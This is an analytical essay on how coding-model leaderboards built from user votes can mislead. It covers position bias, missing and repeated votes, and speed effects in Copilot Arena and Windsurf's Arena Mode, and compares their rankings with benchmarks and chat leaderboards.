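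That spread depends partly on how many votes each group contains, since small groups have erratic win rates. Shared equally, 11,604 votes give each pair of models about 258. Around 119 of these would concern front-end and back-end work and 46 algorithm design. If two models are evenly matched in both, the difference between their win rates in the two groups has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{119} + \frac{0.25}{46}} \approx 0.087$$

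A difference above 0.166 would then arise by chance about 6% of the time, or in two or three of the 45 pairs. The comparison of long and short inputs uses only two-fifths of the votes, so chance alone would produce about four changes, half the number Chi and colleagues found.

By this estimate, chance would produce far fewer than the 14 changes seen for task type. But the server favoured fast pairs, so some pairs received fewer votes than others. A pair with only 60 votes would pass the threshold for task type by chance about 35% of the time. The task analysis also needed the code itself, which some users withheld. If half of the votes came without code, chance would account for about eight of the 14 changes. Chi and colleagues could test whether the changes are due to chance by randomly shuffling the task labels many times and counting the changes in each shuffle.

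GPT-4o-mini assigned each file a task label from a list of categories that the researchers had checked by hand. These labels also have limits, because each describes the whole file, while users vote on only the few lines at the cursor. For example, someone working on a back-end file may be writing a sorting routine.

The result for programming language is more reliable. Its two groups are large and nearly equal in size, so noise should seldom hide a big effect, yet only three pairs changed. A model that programmers prefer for Python will probably do about as well in other languages. The effect of infilling is also clearer than its percentage suggests, because there were seven changes and noise would produce one at most. Infilling may explain the difference from chat votes better than task type does, because it is so rare on the website. Chi and colleagues chose their task comparison to reflect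 the gap between real work and benchmarks, so it is less relevant to the difference from chat votes.

They also suggest that small models do better on material resembling benchmarks, perhaps because their training included too much of it. Qwen 2.5 Coder fits this idea, since it lost ground against two models on front-end and back-end work, three on long inputs and two outside Python. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash also lost more than they gained on front-end and back-end work. But size does not explain the Llama results on the same work. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama in the test, lost ground against four models and gained on one, while the smaller Llama 3.1 70B gained on four.

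Another possible explanation for Qwen's low ranking is that Copilot Arena used its chat version, and the completion prompt may have hurt its performance. This can't fully explain the result, because Qwen also did badly in chat votes, where models weren't asked to fill gaps.

The extension's separate leaderboard for code edits offers more direct support for the importance of the task. Llama 3.1 405B had been in the middle group for completions, but Arena found that it lost most of its editing battles against each of the other five models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well at both tasks. Both leaderboards came from the same tool, but the layout changed along with the task, and the editing leaderboard had far fewer votes.

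To test their explanation fully, Chi and colleagues would have to rank the models separately using votes on tasks most like those in each of the other leaderboards. If task mix explains the differences, a ranking from votes on Python algorithm problems should agree with LiveCodeBench much better than the full ranking does. They do not report such a ranking, and it would have wide margins of error because it would use only 18% of the votes.

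### What automatic tests leave out

Benchmarks might diverge from votes partly because the tasks differ, but also because an automatic test checks whether code works, while a programmer may also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions. Zhong and colleagues tried to measure these other qualities, citing Copilot Arena's low correlations with benchmarks as a motivation.

They wrote 30 instructions about how code should look or be organised, each with a program that checks whether the code follows it. One limits line length, another limits the number of branches in a function, and a third requires documentation in a set format. They added five of these instructions to each of 1,140 problems from BigCodeBench and 1,055 from LiveCodeBench, and tested 31 models.

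To compare the results with human preferences, they combined two scores for each model. $\text{Func}$ is the share of the original problems that the model solved, and $\text{IF}$ is the share of problems on which it followed a single added instruction:

$$\text{combined score} = \alpha\,\text{IF} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{Func}$$

They varied the weight $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and calculated how well the combined score matched the models' ratings on Arena's coding leaderboard, which by then had more than 800,000 votes. A mixture of instruction following and test results gave the best match every time. For the BigCodeBench problems, the rank correlation was highest with 70% of the weight on instruction following. The correlation was also more than 0.1 higher for instruction following alone than for test results alone.

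The older GPT-4o solved more of the original BigCodeBench problems than GPT-5, 49.8% against 46.5%. But Arena's voters rated GPT-5 115 points higher, enough to win about two battles in three. GPT-5 also followed the added instruction more often, in 83% of cases against 77%.

The mixture's advantage is weaker evidence than it seems. Zhong and colleagues chose the best weight using the same models and ratings they used to measure the match. The range of weights includes 0 and 1, which each use one score alone, so the best mixture can never do worse than either score. Two imperfect measures of general ability also often predict better together than apart, whatever else they measure. A stronger test would choose the weight using one group of models and apply it to another.

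For the LiveCodeBench problems, test results alone tracked Arena ratings better than instruction following alone. Zhong and colleagues infer that users care most about correctness in contest programming and more about instructions in everyday coding. But they compared both benchmarks with the same Arena ratings, which do not separate the two kinds of work, so they found only which benchmark scores track those ratings. The LiveCodeBench comparison also included fewer models, 24.

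All of these ratings come from chat votes. In the editor, a programmer waiting for a completion types no instruction, though the surrounding file may imply several, such as how to name variables or handle errors. A suggestion that ignores them could pass every test and still need rewriting. This might help explain Qwen 2.5 Coder's editor ranking, since it followed the added instruction on 71% of the BigCodeBench problems, compared with 77% for GPT-4o and 81% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It does not explain why GPT-4o-mini, which followed the instruction on 76%, came last in the editor.

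## What lopsided and missing votes do to a ranking

In Copilot Arena, users took the upper suggestion 86% of the time, and most of the suggestions the server sent led to no vote. The preference for the upper suggestion makes the gaps between models look smaller than they are, and the missing votes could in principle change the order. Comparisons between leaderboards usually overlook both problems and treat each vote as a considered choice between two outputs.

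### The pull of the upper suggestion

Because the order is random, the better suggestion should be on top about half the time. Chi and colleagues asked whether users were pressing Tab out of habit, since Shift-Tab is more awkward to press. They concluded from the decision times that habit was not the explanation. Users took a median of six seconds to choose the upper suggestion and nine seconds to choose the lower one.

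Six seconds is long for a reflex, but people may have spent it reading only the upper suggestion or thinking about their own code. Chi and colleagues measured how similar the two suggestions were in each battle, leaving out comments and pairs that were identical or very different. Users who took the lower suggestion spent longer when the two were similar, as people would if they were comparing them. Users who took the upper one did not, so many of them probably accepted it without looking closely at the alternative.

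In the first month's data, Arena put the share of votes for the upper suggestion at 82%. The later figure of 86% cannot come from the same 10,000 votes plus 1,604 new ones, because the share would not have reached 86% even if every new vote had gone to the upper suggestion. The two analyses must have selected their votes differently, and neither explains how.

Arena also found that position did not affect all models equally. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 86.7% of its battles when its suggestion was on top and 23.4% when it was at the bottom, while Gemini 1.5 Flash won 85% and 12.8%. If the bias were equally strong for both models, Sonnet would lead by about six percentage points in each position, instead of 1.7 on top and 10.6 at the bottom. With 10,000 votes spread evenly over nine models, chance would rarely produce such a contrast, although Arena may have picked this pair because it was striking.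 Perhaps users accept the upper suggestion unless the lower one stands out, which would make a model's quality matter most when its suggestion is at the bottom. Arena said it was still looking for the reason, and Chi and colleagues' later paper gives no win rates by model and position.

### How position bias shrinks the gaps

Random order largely protects the ranking itself, because each model gets the favoured place in about half of its battles. It does not protect the size of the gaps. A Bradley-Terry calculation can allow for position by adding one number, $\delta$, for the advantage of being on top:

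$$P(m \text{ on top beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'} + \delta)}}$$

*Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) traces this kind of term to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977 and uses it for the advantage of playing white in chess. Chi and colleagues fitted their ranking without such a term. If two models are equally good and the upper suggestion wins 86% of the time, $\delta$ is $\ln(0.86/0.14)$, or about 1.8.

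Suppose one model's true lead over another is $x$. It is on top in half of their battles and at the bottom in the other half, so its overall win rate is

$$W(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+\delta)}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-\delta)}}\right]$$

When $x$ is small, each extra unit of lead raises this win rate by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of votes for the upper suggestion. Without position bias, $p$ would be 0.5 and the increase would be 0.25. A calculation that leaves out $\delta$ treats the smaller increase as a smaller lead:

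$$\frac{\text{fitted gap}}{\text{true gap}} \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{0.25} = 4 \times 0.86 \times 0.14 \approx 0.48$$

So the published gaps would be about half their true size. At the earlier rate of 82%, they would be about 59% of it.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive the same factor for AI models that judge other models' answers, and write it as $1 - D^2$, where $D$ is the difference between the shares of the two positions. With 86% and 14%, $D$ is 0.72 and the factor is again 0.48. They estimated each AI judge's position bias on one set of prompts and then measured the shrinkage on another. Across 15 judges, the logarithms of the predicted and measured factors correlated at 0.99. The same mathematics applies to human voters, provided their bias works like a constant $\delta$.

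Liu and colleagues also found that leaving position out of the calculation can change a ranking when judges differ in how biased they are. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, Anthropic's claude-v1 ranked first when position was left out. With position included, GPT-4 ranked first, in agreement with human votes. Copilot Arena's users may also differ in how strongly they favour the upper suggestion, so correcting for position could change its ranking even though the order is random.

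### What the gap between first and last might really be

Chi and colleagues publish no scores corrected for position, so the corrected win rates here are a separate calculation. The fitted gap between the first and last models is 0.22, which is a 55.5% win rate under their formula. Dividing 0.22 by 0.48 gives about 0.46, which means users would choose the stronger model about 61% of the time if neither position had an advantage.

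The correction assumes that all users compare both suggestions and favor the upper one to the same degree. But 72% of the votes might be automatic presses of Tab by people who never compare the two, and the other 28% might come from attentive users with no position bias. Attentive users would choose the upper suggestion half the time, which adds 14 points to the 72% and gives the observed 86%. Because the order is random, the stronger model would win half of the automatic votes, so it would need about 70% of the attentive votes to win 55.5% overall.

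If the published scores are base-10 logarithms of the odds, as their narrow margins of error suggest, every gap is larger:

| Units of the published scores | Win rate in all votes | If all users lean equally | If 72% of votes are automatic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural logarithms | 55.5% | 61% | 70% |
| Base-10 logarithms | 62% | 73% | 94% |

A 94% win rate seems too high for completions of a few lines, so it is unlikely that the scores are base-10 logarithms and 72% of votes are automatic.

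The decision times also make it unlikely that 72% of all votes were automatic. If they were, automatic votes would make up 84% of the votes for the upper suggestion. But half of the votes for the upper suggestion took six seconds or more, so at least a third of those upper votes would have been both automatic and slow. This could happen if people read the upper suggestion and ignored the lower one, but not if they pressed Tab without looking.

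Chi and colleagues recorded the models, their positions and the delay before each vote, so they could test which explanation fits better. If 72% of votes are automatic, the upper suggestion should win at least 72% of battles, however much better the model behind the lower one is. If all users favor the upper suggestion to the same degree, its share of wins should keep falling as the other model's lead grows. An experiment could settle the question more directly by putting a deliberately broken suggestion on top in a few battles, or by making Tab accept the lower suggestion for some users.

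Leaving out position also makes the ranking noisier. The average model took part in about 2,300 votes, so it has about a one-in-three chance of being shown on top more than 51% or less than 49% of the time. Each extra percentage point on top raises its overall win rate by about 0.7 points, which is enough to swap neighbours in the middle of the table. A position term would remove this effect of chance. With the upper suggestion winning 86% of votes, the term would separate closely matched models about as well as doubling the number of votes.

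### Position bias in chat votes

Chat websites usually show answers side by side, and choosing one answer takes no more effort than choosing the other. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that the model labelled A won 49.94% of 137,293 decisive votes on Compar:IA, a comparison website run by the French government. The paper concludes that position bias is negligible, but it also describes the dataset as balanced by construction. If the dataset's compilers reassigned the labels A and B, the figure would not reveal a bias towards one side of the screen.

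Arena found a bias towards the response on the left in the battles it inserts into ordinary chats, and it now corrects for this. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes collected within a chat application. Its ranking model includes a constant term, which would absorb a preference for one side. *DSArena* includes a position term when analysing which features of a report win votes, but not when calculating its leaderboard. Copilot Arena could add a position term to its ranking without any new data.

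### Suggestions that led to no vote

Over three months, Chi and colleagues served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions. Users may not have seen every suggestion the server sent, because a programmer who resumes typing may never look at the suggestion.

Other counts are very different. In November 2024, Arena reported over 100,000 completions and over 10,000 battles, or about ten completions per battle. In April 2025, Chi and colleagues also reported over 100,000 completions, but with 25,000 battles. Their February preprint had already reported 4.5 million suggestions. These totals probably measure different things, so the share of visible pairs that ended in a vote is unknown.

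Many chat prompts also go without a vote. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports over 600,000 prompts and about 250,000 votes and reactions. One vote can cover a conversation with several prompts, so the share of conversations with a vote may be higher than these totals suggest.

A low voting rate doesn't distort a ranking if the recorded votes resemble the missing ones, but it can reverse the ranking if people vote more often on the kind of code where the weaker model does well. In the invented example below, model A is better at difficult code and model B is slightly better at routine code. Users accept a suggestion for half of the routine gaps but write most of the difficult code themselves.

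| Kind of code | Gaps | Would prefer A | Would prefer B | Share that end in a vote | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 100 | 40 | 60 | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| Difficult | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 80 | 30% | 28 | 32 |

Model A would win 60% of its battles if users voted every time, but with the votes they actually cast, it wins 47% and ranks second. More votes of the same kind would only make the wrong order look more certain. There is no evidence that this happened in Copilot Arena, but its recorded votes cannot rule it out.

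Long delays may similarly affect which votes are collected, since users accept fewer suggestions when they have to wait. Votes on slow models come only from people who waited, perhaps because they had stopped at a difficult point. A slow model that is especially good at difficult code would then score higher than if everyone had voted, even though the delay cannot directly favour one of two suggestions that appear together.

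On DSArena, where an analysis takes 12 minutes on average, users sometimes stopped an unfinished run after the competing one had finished. About 81% of these stops came within ten minutes. The slower analysis won 69.3% of recorded votes, but if stopped runs led to no vote, this figure leaves out some cases where users lost patience.

Unlike Arena's chat, Copilot Arena has no "both are bad" option, so its recorded votes do not distinguish a programmer who rejects both suggestions from one who never looked. A model that writes useless code is therefore not penalized when its opponent's code is useless too.

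Scale AI tries to limit selective voting by letting users skip a comparison only before they see any of the answers, so the decision to skip cannot depend on how good the answers are. After that, users can choose either answer, "both good" or "both bad". Requiring a vote in an editor would interrupt the work that the vote is supposed to reflect. It would be less intrusive to count a pair as rejected if it stayed on the screen for a few seconds before the user typed something else.

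### Users who vote many times

Copilot Arena users cast an average of seven votes each, but the number probably varied widely from person to person. By April 2025, Carnegie Mellon University counted about 500 daily users out of more than 3,000 overall. Regular users may have cast a large share of the votes, although "Copilot Arena" doesn't report how many votes each person cast.

A few heavy users can outweigh everyone else. Suppose nine people each cast three votes for model A and two for model B, while a tenth person casts 11 votes for model A and 44 for model B. Model A gets 38 of the 100 votes, even though nine of the ten people prefer it. If each person counted equally, its share would be 56%.

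Repeated voting also makes the margins of error too narrow. Chi and colleagues resampled individual votes, which treats seven votes from one person as if they came from seven different people. If each user casts $k$ votes and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, the true margins are wider by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With seven votes per user and a correlation of 0.1 between votes from the same user, the margins of error should be about 26% wider than if all votes were independent. The difference grows if a few people cast most of the votes. Because the extension recorded a user ID with each vote, Chi and colleagues could resample whole users instead of individual votes, or give each user the same weight.

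Chat leaderboards have the same problem, and some have tried to limit it. LMArena, as Arena was then known, reported that its chat website collected about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in its first three months, or fewer than three per address on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that the site limits how many votes can come from one address. Scale AI allows each verified person one account and reports that people with fewer than 20 battles supply 95.3% of its data.

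Some chat visitors vote many times in one sitting. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, found that about 70% of votes were the first in their session, while the longest session had 118. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. This could reflect heavy voters' tastes, but models in later battles also had to continue from earlier answers, often written by other models. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash fell less when the previous answer came from a Gemini model.

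Outsiders can do little to check how much heavy voters affect rankings on these sites. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that Arena's released data does not identify voters, and Zilinskas and colleagues note the same gap in Compar:IA's data. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that removing very few votes can change the top ranks, if they are the votes that most affect the leaderboard. This worst case does not show that heavy users changed any ranking, but it does show how few votes can decide the order of closely matched models.

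Careless voters can also change a ranking. In a simulation with 55,000 chat votes, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that making 10% of the votes careless could move two of three models by five places. It suggests finding such voters by comparing each person's preferences with everyone else's. Copilot Arena's data would allow a simpler check, because someone who took the upper suggestion in all of 50 battles was probably not comparing the two.

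### What the adjusted ranking can rule out

Chi and colleagues showed completions simultaneously and in random order. They also added length and delay to the Bradley-Terry calculation to test whether these could explain the ranking. Longer completions did better (coefficient 0.21, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.32). Slower responses did worse (coefficient −0.17, 95% interval −0.33 to 0.00), but this effect could be chance because the interval reaches zero.

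These coefficients apply to a "normalized difference" between the two suggestions, which Chi and colleagues do not define further. If they divided the difference in length by the combined length, as Arena does for chat answers, a completion twice as long as the other would gain 0.07, which equals DeepSeek Coder's lead over Codestral. Leaving out position should shrink these coefficients too, so the real effect of length may be about twice as large.

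The effect of delay is harder to interpret, because users saw both suggestions at the same time and could not tell which had arrived first. If the effect is real, slow responses must differ in some other way. For example, a model may take longer when the code is difficult, and then write a worse completion. The coefficient is therefore a poor measure of how much users dislike waiting.

A preference for longer code may not extend to other tasks. Arena found that people comparing code edits side by side in Copilot Arena tended to prefer models that wrote shorter responses, but it cautioned that those models may simply have been better.

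The adjustment changed no model's strength by more than 0.01, and all the tiers stayed the same. So length and delay do not explain why DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led or why GPT-4o-mini came last. The adjusted calculation still had no term for position, and it used only the votes people cast.

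## Windsurf's Arena Mode and the effect of speed

Copilot Arena's users judged a few lines of code at a time. On 30 January 2026, Cognition brought in-workflow votes to much larger pieces of work with Arena Mode, a feature in its code editor, Windsurf. The launch announcement, *Wave 14* (2026), argues that people on comparison websites test models without their own code and tools, and that those sites cannot include all the material an agent needs. Arena Mode let users vote for whichever agent finished first, so its rankings measure speed as well as quality.

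### Two agents in one codebase

Suppose the programmer with the invoice program wants it to accept credit notes too, which means changing several files. In Arena Mode she types the request once, and two copies of Windsurf's agent, Cascade, work on it in parallel, each using a different model. According to Cognition's documentation, *Arena Mode*, each agent gets its own "worktree", a separate working copy of the project made with the version-control tool Git, so neither can overwrite the other's changes.

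The developer can run both versions, accept or reject changes in each, and send follow-up questions to both agents or only one. Once she has decided, she presses a button marked "X is better". Windsurf discards the other conversation, and her next request builds on the chosen result and again goes to two models. She can pick the models herself or let Windsurf draw two at random from a "battle group", in which case their names stay hidden until she presses the button.

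An Arena Mode vote can cover a whole job, whereas Copilot Arena's users voted before the code had run, and chat visitors may never use the answer they choose. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*, which presents the first results, reports an average conversation length of three to six turns and lists tasks that include finding bugs, running terminal commands and answering questions about the codebase. Because programmers can try the code before they vote, their choices may reflect both how it reads and whether it works.

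The larger unit also lets more factors affect the result. If she sends the two agents different follow-ups, one may win partly because she gave it better instructions. Testing can be difficult too. By default, Windsurf copies only files tracked by Git into each worktree. Programmers usually keep passwords and local settings out of Git, so a program that needs them may not run in either copy until she sets up a way to add them.

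### Whether to hold back the faster answer

Unlike chat arenas and Copilot Arena, Arena Mode lets a user take the first result that is good enough while the other agent is still working. Cognition considers this the most important difference between Arena Mode and other leaderboards.

Holding answers back keeps the vote about their content and keeps the models anonymous, because speed can reveal which model is answering. Teo, Jha and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing SWE-1.5* that Cognition's coding model, SWE-1.5, writes up to 950 tokens a second, six times as fast as Claude Haiku 4.5 and 13 times as fast as Claude Sonnet 4.5. At those rates, the three models would take about 2, 13 and 27 seconds to write 2,000 tokens. Agents also spend time running commands, which narrows the gap, but a regular Windsurf user could still often guess which side was SWE-1.5. The user's expectations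 about a familiar model would then influence the vote even though the names were hidden.

A model's speed also depends partly on the computers that run it. Teo and colleagues attribute SWE-1.5's speed to a partnership with the chip company Cerebras. The same model on slower hardware would write the same code but win fewer votes, so a ranking that reflects speed applies to a particular service at a particular time. It is less useful to a company that plans to run the model on its own machines.

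Cognition, however, argues that holding answers back penalises fast models for an advantage people care about. It says some models use up to ten times as much reasoning as their peers for slightly better output, and a test that ignores waiting time favours them. With a fast model, a programmer can send a short request, look at the result and correct it. Cognition suggests that three such turns may produce better code than one long, careful prompt to a slower model. Programmers can't work this way in a test that makes both agents equally slow.

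The choice of rule can reverse a ranking without any change in the models. In the invented example below, a slow model takes 25 seconds per request and a fast one takes five. Cognition describes a similar difference for SWE-1.5, which cut some tasks from more than 20 seconds to under five. In the example, users who see both answers prefer the slow model's on 60% of routine requests and 70% of difficult ones. When they don't have to wait for the slow answer, they accept the fast one immediately on 40 of the 60 routine requests and compare both answers in full on all other requests.

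| Kind of request | Requests | Votes for slow / fast, answers held back | Fast answer accepted early | Votes for slow / fast, no holding back |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 60 | 36 / 24 | 40 | 12 / 48 |
| Difficult | 40 | 28 / 12 | 0 | 28 / 12 |
| Total | 100 | 64 / 36 | 40 | 40 / 60 |

The slow model wins 64% of battles when answers are held back, which puts it 100 points ahead on the usual leaderboard scale. When they aren't held back, it wins 40% and is 70 points behind.

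It doesn't take many early choices to do this. If users prefer the slow model in a share $q$ of full comparisons, and accept the fast answer early on a share $a$ of all requests regardless of difficulty, the slow model wins $q(1-a)$ of the battles. It falls behind when

$$a > 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

For $q = 0.64$, that happens once users accept the fast answer early on about 22% of requests.

Whether the fast model deserves its lead depends on how much work its answers need after the vote, which neither rule measures. The 40 early choices save 20 seconds each, or about 13 minutes in total. That is worthwhile if the slower answers were only tidier. But if two of the accepted answers contain faults that each take ten minutes to find and fix, the fixes take longer than the time saved. Choosing early also makes such faults easier to miss, because the programmer never sees a second solution that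 might have exposed them.

Cognition could record whether the second agent had finished when the user voted, then rank the models separately on early votes and full comparisons. The full comparisons would still not be a random sample, because they would come from requests on which the first answer didn't satisfy the user. A cleaner test would be to pick a random tenth of battles and show neither answer until both were ready, since the requests would then be alike with and without the wait.

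### The first 40,000 votes

Arena Mode collected 40,000 votes in a week, more than three times as many as Chi and colleagues analysed from three months of Copilot Arena. Cognition calculated the scores with Arena's published ranking method and reported several upsets in February 2026:

- Gemini 3 Flash and Grok Code Fast, two models built for speed, beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, beat GPT-5.2.
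- Gemini 3 Pro did better on its low reasoning setting than on high, and GPT-5.2 did better on low than on medium.
- SWE-1.5 beat Claude Haiku 4.5.

A product manager at Cognition concluded that "the people want speed". The company's explanation is that for many tasks, perhaps most, either the first answer was good enough or the slower one wasn't enough better to justify the wait.

The results for reasoning settings are the best evidence for this. A reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, so comparing settings holds the model fixed. More reasoning usually improves code or leaves it about as good, and always takes more time. But extra reasoning could also have led the models to make larger changes than users wanted, which would lose votes even if both agents finished at the same time. Cognition's announcement doesn't give the size of these two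 gaps.

Gemini 3 Flash's win is weaker evidence that speed affects votes. In December 2025, Flash had already solved 57.6% of problems at the first attempt on SWE-rebench, an automatic test of coding agents, against 56.5% for the larger Gemini 3 Pro. If Flash's code was at least as good as Pro's, it could have won without being faster.

Cognition chose which models could be compared. At launch it offered one group of "fast" models and one of "smart" models, and its documentation later describes three groups: Frontier, Fast and a Hybrid of the two. Claude Haiku belongs to Fast and GPT-5.2 to Frontier, so they are compared directly only in a mixed group or when a user selects both. Their relative ranking may therefore depend largely on indirect comparisons through other models. Speed also matters most in the direct battles, because users can vote early for Haiku when its opponent is slow, whereas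 it has little time advantage over another fast model. The Bradley-Terry model can account for this if the advantage grows steadily with the difference in speed. But if users accept any adequate answer that comes within ten seconds, no single strength score will predict Haiku's results against both kinds of opponent.

Cognition also made all battle groups free for the first seven days, so some early votes may have come from people who mainly wanted free access to expensive models and pressed "X is better" just to continue. The launch announcement promised that two runs would later cost the same as one, but the documentation describes charging for both. If both runs are charged, the people most willing to keep voting would be those with spare credits or with tasks hard enough to justify a second attempt.

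Cognition also didn't publish results by task or type of user. It says Windsurf's tasks focus less on throwaway web pages than those on public websites do, but the leaderboard doesn't show whether fast models won on quick questions while slower ones won on difficult bugs. That breakdown would be very useful to a programmer, who could use a different model for each kind of task.

Cognition acknowledged that it looked questionable for its own model to rank so well on its own leaderboard. The company had chosen the groups and the voting rule, and it had built SWE-1.5 for the speed that the rule rewards. That does not make the rule wrong, and Cognition published confidence intervals with the scores. But the result for SWE-1.5 is hard to check because other companies couldn't run the same test on Windsurf's users.

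### The final ranking

Cognition's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026) gives the final scores, dated 30 June 2026:

| Rank | Model | Score | 95% margin |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,098 | ±14 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,081 | ±19 |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,058 | ±18 |
| 4 | GPT-5.4 | 1,031 | ±23 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.6 | 1,028 | ±65 |
| 6 | GPT-5.5 | 1,022 | ±44 |
| 7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,015 | ±30 |
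| 8 | GPT-5.2 | 1,011 | ±18 |
| 9 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 959 | ±27 |
| 10 | Gemini 3 Flash | 953 | ±28 |
| 11 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 937 | ±28 |
| 12 | GPT-5.3-Codex Spark | 914 | ±35 |
| 13 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 911 | ±28 |

If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin for the gap between them is

$$\sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two margins in the table. By this measure only one pair of neighbours is clearly separated: GPT-5.2 leads GPT-5.3-Codex by 52 points, with a margin of 32. Cognition had reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 with statistical significance, but in the final table the gap is 17 points and its margin is 24. Claude Haiku 4.5's win over GPT-5.2 had shrunk to four points, with a margin of 35.

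Larger gaps are more reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 is 187 points ahead of Grok Code Fast 1, so it should win about 75% of their battles. Copilot Arena's published scores span at most 88 points on this scale. Models may differ more on whole jobs than on short completions, but users' strong tendency to choose the upper suggestion also compressed Copilot Arena's scores.

The final ranking supports "the people want speed" less than the February upsets did. Three Claude models that were not built mainly for speed rank highest, while Grok Code Fast 1 and GPT-5.3-Codex Spark, which were built for speed, come last. Spark trails GPT-5.3-Codex by 45 points, just more than the margin of 44. So even under a rule that rewards finishing first, speed did not make up for these models' other weaknesses. Early choices may still have helped them, and they might have scored even lower against opponents whose answers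 arrived at the same time.

Some of February's claims cannot be checked against this table. It has one row per model, without separate reasoning settings, and lists Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. It includes none of Cognition's models, not even SWE-1.5. The company notes that some "model tiers" never appeared on the leaderboard but does not explain why SWE-1.5 is absent.

The margins are also wide for a system that gathered 40,000 votes in its first week. On the web-development leaderboard of Arena, whose ranking method Cognition adopted, models with 700 to 800 votes have margins of about 28 points. If the same relationship holds in Cognition's table, several of its models have fewer than a thousand votes each. Cognition does not report the final number of votes. The final scores may use only some of them, or voting may have been spread over many models and settings that the table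 leaves out.

### The same models on Arena

Arena's coding leaderboard also ranks models working as agents, but they build web applications rather than work on users' existing projects. The two leaderboards' scores have different starting points, so the table below compares the score gaps between models that appear on both. The two comparisons with Claude Opus 4.6 use Arena's scores from 1 April 2026, in the middle of Arena Mode's voting period. The others use a later version, which lists 128 models, up from 59 in April. Some gaps are ranges because Arena lists some models under several settings. Models are matched across the leaderboards by maker, price and maximum input length.

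| First model minus second | Arena Mode | Arena, coding agents | Is the difference larger than the error? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 − Claude Opus 4.5 | +17 ± 24 | +52 to +81 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 − Gemini 3.1 Pro | +161 ± 31 | +87 to +90 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 − Gemini 3.1 Pro | +78 ± 41 | about −110 | Yes, order reversed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 − Gemini 3 Flash | +62 ± 41 | −109 to −54 | Yes, order reversed |
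| GPT-5.4 − Claude Haiku 4.5 | +16 ± 38 | +58 to +134 | Barely, at GPT-5.4's lowest score |
| Kimi K2.6 − Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13 ± 72 | +180 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.6 − Gemini 3 Flash | +75 ± 71 | +71 to +126 | No |

The last column accounts for the errors on both leaderboards. Claude Haiku 4.5 did far better in Windsurf than on Arena against all four models it is compared with here. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro would make sense if users often accepted a quick answer from a small model. Speed is a less convincing explanation for its lead over Gemini 3 Flash, which is also small and fast.

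The tasks may explain part of that reversal. A model that makes attractive new web pages isn't necessarily good at repairing an old codebase. The agent software could matter too, since every model in Arena Mode worked through Cascade, and some may have used its tools better than others. Both Gemini models did worse against Claude in Windsurf than on Arena, possibly because they didn't work well with Cascade, but a difference in users' tastes could have produced the same votes.

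Gemini 3 Flash was also closer to GPT-5.4 in chat votes on code than in Arena Mode. On 14 May 2026, the coding category of Arena's text leaderboard had GPT-5.4, on its high reasoning setting, at 1,527 points, Kimi K2.6 at 1,519 and Gemini 3 Flash at 1,509. Flash was 18 points behind GPT-5.4 in chat, compared with 78 in Arena Mode, where the margin of error is 36. The 60-point difference between those gaps would exceed the error even if each chat score had a margin of 12. For Kimi K2.6, the Arena Mode margin is too wide to show any disagreement with chat.

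Some Arena Mode results match the chat rankings. *The Evolution of AI LM Rankings Over the Last 3 Years* (2026), by the bank MUFG, reproduces Arena's general text ranking for 8 April, in which the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are 26th and 27th and GPT-5.2 on its high setting is 40th. Sonnet also led GPT-5.2 in Arena Mode, by 47 points with a margin of error of 25. The clearest disagreements involve Claude Haiku and the two Gemini models, and only some of them fit a preference for speed.

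### Votes for one person or one team

Arena Mode gave each user a personal leaderboard, based only on that user's votes, in addition to the global one. This fits the launch announcement's argument that a general ranking may be a poor guide to choosing a model for, say, a Java codebase. Personal leaderboards also prevent people who vote often from having more influence than everyone else on the results a user sees.

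Personal rankings need more votes than most people would cast, though. If a programmer prefers one model to another 60% of the time, she would need about 100 battles between them to measure that preference to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, and 13 models make 78 pairs. Combining results through the Bradley-Terry model reduces the number of battles needed for each pair, but a personal ranking would still be rough for a long time, and new models would keep arriving. Cognition said it might later offer leaderboards for larger teams, which could pool votes from people working on the same code. The final leaderboard covers only Windsurf's users as a whole.

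### Why the leaderboard ended

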